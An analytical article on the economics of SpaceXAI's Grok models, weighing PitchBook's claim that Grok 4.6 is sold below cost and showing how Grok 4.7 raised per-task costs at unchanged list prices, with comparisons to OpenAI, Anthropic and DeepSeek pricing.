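The published case that SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.6 below cost is weak because it leaves out what customers pay for input, which is most of the bill for agent work. A buyer's costs are more likely to rise at unchanged list prices than through a price increase. SpaceXAI kept the $2 and $6 rates for Grok 4.7 in September, but the average task at the default effort setting cost 47 percent more than on Grok 4.6.

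### The case for a subsidy

In July, PitchBook estimated that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve. It took the midpoint, $7, and calculated the profit margin as

1 − 7 ÷ output price

At Grok's price of $6, the formula gives a loss of 17 percent. Grok would break even if the serving cost were $6 and lose 33 percent if it were $8. The same formula gives Claude Opus 4.8, priced at $25, a margin of 72 percent.

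Output is expensive to serve because a model can process a whole prompt in one pass but has to generate its reply one token at a time. For each new token, the hardware reads the model and the conversation from memory. Providers reduce the cost by handling many customers' requests together, so one read of the model serves all of them. A company with busy servers therefore pays much less per token than one with idle servers.

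PitchBook also argues that SpaceX's AI business loses money. It puts the segment's operating loss at about $6.4 billion in fiscal 2025, against recurring revenue of $3.2 billion a year, and calls SpaceX's willingness to cover the loss "a balance-sheet decision rather than a business model." If SpaceX stopped covering the loss, SpaceXAI might have to charge more.

### Problems with the estimate

PitchBook doesn't show how it arrived at $6 to $8. It also applies the $7 midpoint to every model on its chart, including GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest, which was then priced at $6 per million output tokens. Ten days later OpenAI cut that price to $1.20. If Luna cost $7 to serve, OpenAI would be losing $5.80 on every million output tokens, so Luna probably costs far less.

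DeepSeek's prices also suggest that $7 is too high for many models. Willison lists V4 Flash at 304 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and in early August DeepSeek sold its output for under 30 cents per million tokens. He lists another DeepSeek model, presumably V4 Pro, at 1.7 trillion parameters. V4 Pro's output costs $3.96 at peak times, after the August increase. DeepSeek could be selling at a loss too, so its prices don't establish what Grok costs to serve, but they show that size alone doesn't have to push the cost to $7.

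The bigger problem is the missing input revenue. The table uses PitchBook's $7 for output and shows how much of the customer's payment is left to cover the cost of processing the input.

| Request to Grok 4.6 | Customer pays | Cost of output at $7 | Left for input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with 1,000 tokens of input and 5,300 of output | 3.4 cents | 3.7 cents | −0.3 cents |
| PitchBook's own example, 60,000 of input and 12,000 of output | 19.2 cents | 8.4 cents | 10.8 cents |
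| Agent turn with 100,000 cached, 5,000 new and 1,000 of output | 6.6 cents | 0.7 cents | 5.9 cents |

Only the short question is certain to lose money. On PitchBook's example, SpaceXAI would make a profit unless processing input cost it more than $1.80 per million tokens, and PitchBook describes that processing as cheap. The agent turn looks even more profitable, although the $7 cost estimate may be too low for it, because a long record takes up scarce memory while the model writes. If the $7 already includes the cost of input, the margin on PitchBook's example is 56 percent.

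The segment's $6.4 billion loss in 2025 doesn't show that tokens are underpriced either. If all $3.2 billion of its revenue had come from output sold at $6 that cost $7 to serve, the shortfall would have been about $530 million, or 8 percent of the loss. At a serving cost of $8, it would have been 17 percent. Most of the loss must have come from something else, presumably training, data centres and staff. The loss also came before Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 went on sale.

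A price can cover the cost of serving a model but not the cost of training it. In that case SpaceX is still subsidizing its customers, but raising the price would drive some of them away and wouldn't recover money it has already spent.

### The case for cheap serving

SpaceX owns large data centres, including its Colossus site in Memphis, so it doesn't pay a landlord's profit on them. It still pays for chips, buildings and power, but most of those costs are the same whether the servers are busy or idle, which gives SpaceXAI a reason to fill spare capacity at a low price. Amazon's half-price tier for non-urgent work sells Grok 4.6 output at $3, which fits this explanation better than it fits a serving cost of $7.

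Grok 4.6 was probably also cheap to develop, because it seems to use the same base model as Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI doesn't say so outright, but it describes Grok 4.6 as building on Grok 4.5 and mentions a new, larger base model only for Grok 4.7. If the base is the same, a token should cost about the same to serve on either model, and SpaceXAI could keep the $6 price without reducing its margin.

Serving costs also fall over time. OpenAI's Sarah Friar wrote in her July essay that engineering work had cut the company's end-to-end serving costs by 20 percent. The same improvement would lower PitchBook's $7 estimate to $5.60 and turn Grok's 17 percent loss on output into a 7 percent profit. PitchBook says that each generation of models cuts serving costs by a factor of two or three, so an estimate from July may already be out of date.

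Neither side can cite a disclosed serving cost for Grok 4.6. The argument that the price is subsidized relies on an unexplained estimate, and the argument that the model is efficient to run relies on indirect evidence. The arithmetic on input tokens supports the efficiency argument for long agent jobs, but xAI may well lose money on short questions with long answers.

PitchBook also argued that xAI had no workplace product to sell its models through, but it gave little weight to Cursor, which SpaceX was already buying. A cheap in-house model lowers the cost of running Cursor's subscriptions, so SpaceX has a reason to keep Grok inexpensive even if direct sales to developers earn little.

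### Grok 4.7 kept the price but not the cost

SpaceXAI said in its launch post for Grok 4.7 that it serves the model at the same price and speed as Grok 4.6, although the new base model is larger. A larger model normally costs more per token to serve, so SpaceXAI either had room in its margin or accepted a smaller one. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) reported in November that the company had also cut prices for its agent tools by as much as 50 percent.

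Customers still paid more per task. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026), citing Artificial Analysis's measurements, gives $3.74 per task for Grok 4.7 at xhigh, the highest effort setting, and $1.86 for Grok 4.6. The claim that the cost doubled comes from these figures, but the Grok 4.6 figure is for high effort. At xhigh, Grok 4.6 cost $2.32, so the increase at equal effort was 61 percent. At high, the default for both models, the increase was 47 percent, which puts Grok 4.7 at about $2.73.

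This was the second large increase in a row. All the costs below are for high effort on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index.

| Model | Released | Input and output price | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | $2 and $6 | $1.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | $2 and $6 | $1.86 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | $2 and $6 | about $2.73 |

A customer who moved to each new release at the default setting would be paying 2.6 times as much per task after 11 weeks. When Grok 4.5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its low cost to cheap tokens and low token use. The tokens are still cheap, but SpaceXAI's newer models use many more.

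At least four fifths of the $1.42 increase in cost per task from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 came from input, though Digital Matters attributes the increase to output, which it says roughly doubled. Grok 4.6 wrote about 38,000 tokens per task at xhigh, and another 38,000 would cost 23 cents. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) puts the figure for Grok 4.7 at 81,000, which would add 26 cents. Grok 4.7 must be taking more turns, carrying longer records or missing the cache more often.

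A training decision may partly explain this. Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for 12 September, then said it needed a few more days. *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the likely reason was that training had penalized long replies too heavily, so the model stopped early on hard tasks and didn't check its work carefully. If SpaceXAI relaxed that penalty before the launch, customers got a more persistent model but paid for its longer replies.

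Grok 4.7 was worth its higher cost for some work. SpaceXAI's launch table compares Grok 4.7 at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high, the same settings at which the cost doubled. If the scores are treated as success rates, and $3.74 and $1.86 as the costs of an attempt, Grok 4.7 is cheaper per completed task when its score is more than about twice Grok 4.6's.

| Benchmark | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.7, xhigh | Grok 4.7 is cheaper once a failure costs |
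|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 20.3% | 38.0% | $0.30 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8% | 19.6% | $6 |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0% | 64.0% | $7 |
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 40.4% | 46.3% | $11 |

On Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.7's success rate rose almost as much as its cost, so it is the better choice unless failures cost almost nothing. Its gains on the other benchmarks are smaller, and a company with automated tests might do better to stay with Grok 4.6. The break-even costs of a failure are rough because they are based on average costs for the index. If attempts cost three times as much on both models, as they may on long coding tasks, the break-even costs triple too.

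### How a task gets dearer at the same list price

A new model can use more tokens on the same task, and so cost more at the same list price, because it reasons for longer, takes more turns or has a different tokenizer.

The effect can be large even between two models with similar prices. In July, The Decoder reported that a task on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at max effort cost five times as much as the same task on Grok 4.5. Input cost $2 on both models. Sonnet's output price was $10, or 1.67 times Grok's, and none of its other rates exceeded Grok's by a larger ratio. Sonnet must therefore have used at least three times as many tokens, yet it scored lower on the index.

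Anthropic also changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, which kept its predecessor's $5 and $25 rates. Commenters in the forum thread *Measuring Claude 4.7's tokenizer costs* put the resulting cost increase at 20 to 30 percent. A 25 percent increase is equivalent to raising the rates to $6.25 and $31.25. One commenter objected that the cost per task might not rise, because the new model did better at lower effort settings. That objection is fair and also applies to Grok 4.7, which at low effort matches Grok 4.6 at xhigh on Artificial Analysis's current index for 38 percent less.

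Buyers are most exposed to unexpected changes in cost when software moves them to a new model automatically. Digital Matters reported that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, switched Grok 4.7 on by default for most organizations. A company that calls the model directly can avoid this by naming the exact version in its requests and repeating its cost trial before it upgrades.

### Whether rivals cut their prices in response

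OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol nine days after Grok 4.6 came out, but there's no direct evidence that Grok was the reason. It had already cut the prices of Luna and Terra two weeks before the Grok 4.6 launch. Those cuts could have been a response to Grok 4.5 or to Meta's cheap Muse Spark 1.1, though Friar attributed them to greater efficiency. DeepSeek raised its prices the day after the launch, so cheaper competition didn't lead every developer to cut prices.

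PitchBook had estimated a 70 percent chance that Anthropic would hold its price through 31 August, meaning no cut of 15 percent or more. Anthropic held its headline prices. It launched Claude Opus 5 in July at the same rates as Opus 4.8, and its only large cut by the deadline was to the price of cached input on its top model.

PitchBook did less well with its broader forecast that developers were dividing the market into premium and cheap tiers rather than fighting a price war. It said that a flagship price cut of 15 percent or more by either Anthropic or OpenAI before the deadline would prove it wrong. On 21 August, OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 20 percent and its output price by a third. OpenAI called the new rates promotional, and PitchBook hadn't said whether a temporary cut would count, but under the test as worded, this counted as a price war.

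By December, Anthropic had also cut its prices. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20 percent less than Fable 5.1, and OpenAI made a similar cut with GPT-6.2 Astra. On a mix of three new input tokens for each output token, Grok 4.6's saving over Anthropic's top model has fallen only from 85 percent in August to 81 percent. On the agent turn used in the earlier comparisons, the saving has fallen from 67 percent to 34 percent, mainly because Anthropic now charges so little for cached input.

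Developers with higher prices could cut them further. Even if PitchBook's $7 serving cost were right, OpenAI would still have a 65 percent margin on Sol's output at $20. Grok's price advantage could therefore keep shrinking even if SpaceXAI keeps its prices the same.

### Grok 4.8 and the retirement of Grok 4.6

According to Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026), SpaceXAI had not released Grok 4.8 by 6 December and had published no price, benchmark results or release date. The rumored date of 9 December comes from a pale number 9 in a teaser image. The model's cost per task can't be calculated without a price and a public version to test.

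Musk's statements about the model could point to a higher or a lower price. He says it has 2.5 trillion parameters, which could make it expensive to serve. But EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that xAI rewrote its software for running models in C and C++, which could lower the cost of each token. Schock adds that a fast variant is meant to answer the simple requests that make up most of the traffic on Grok Bot, the company's assistant.

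Musk's dates for the model have been unreliable. In mid-September he expected it to begin reinforcement learning that week, but by his own account it had only just started on 10 November. A buyer who needs a model now shouldn't wait for this one.

Grok 4.6 was still on sale in early December, and SpaceXAI has not announced a retirement date. The deprecation notice on Artificial Analysis's page refers to that company's own testing schedule. The firm now measures the model's speed and availability every 18 hours instead of every six.

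SpaceXAI does retire some models. It ended API support for grok-build-0.1 on 19 November, and Big Hat Group warned developers still using it that they had to move immediately. But SpaceXAI has kept selling Grok 4.3 and the Grok 4.20 models alongside their successors.

If Grok 4.6 is withdrawn, Grok 4.7 is the obvious replacement, with the same token prices. A company that leaves the effort setting at high should budget about 50% more per task, and one that now runs Grok 4.6 at xhigh should try Grok 4.7 at low first.
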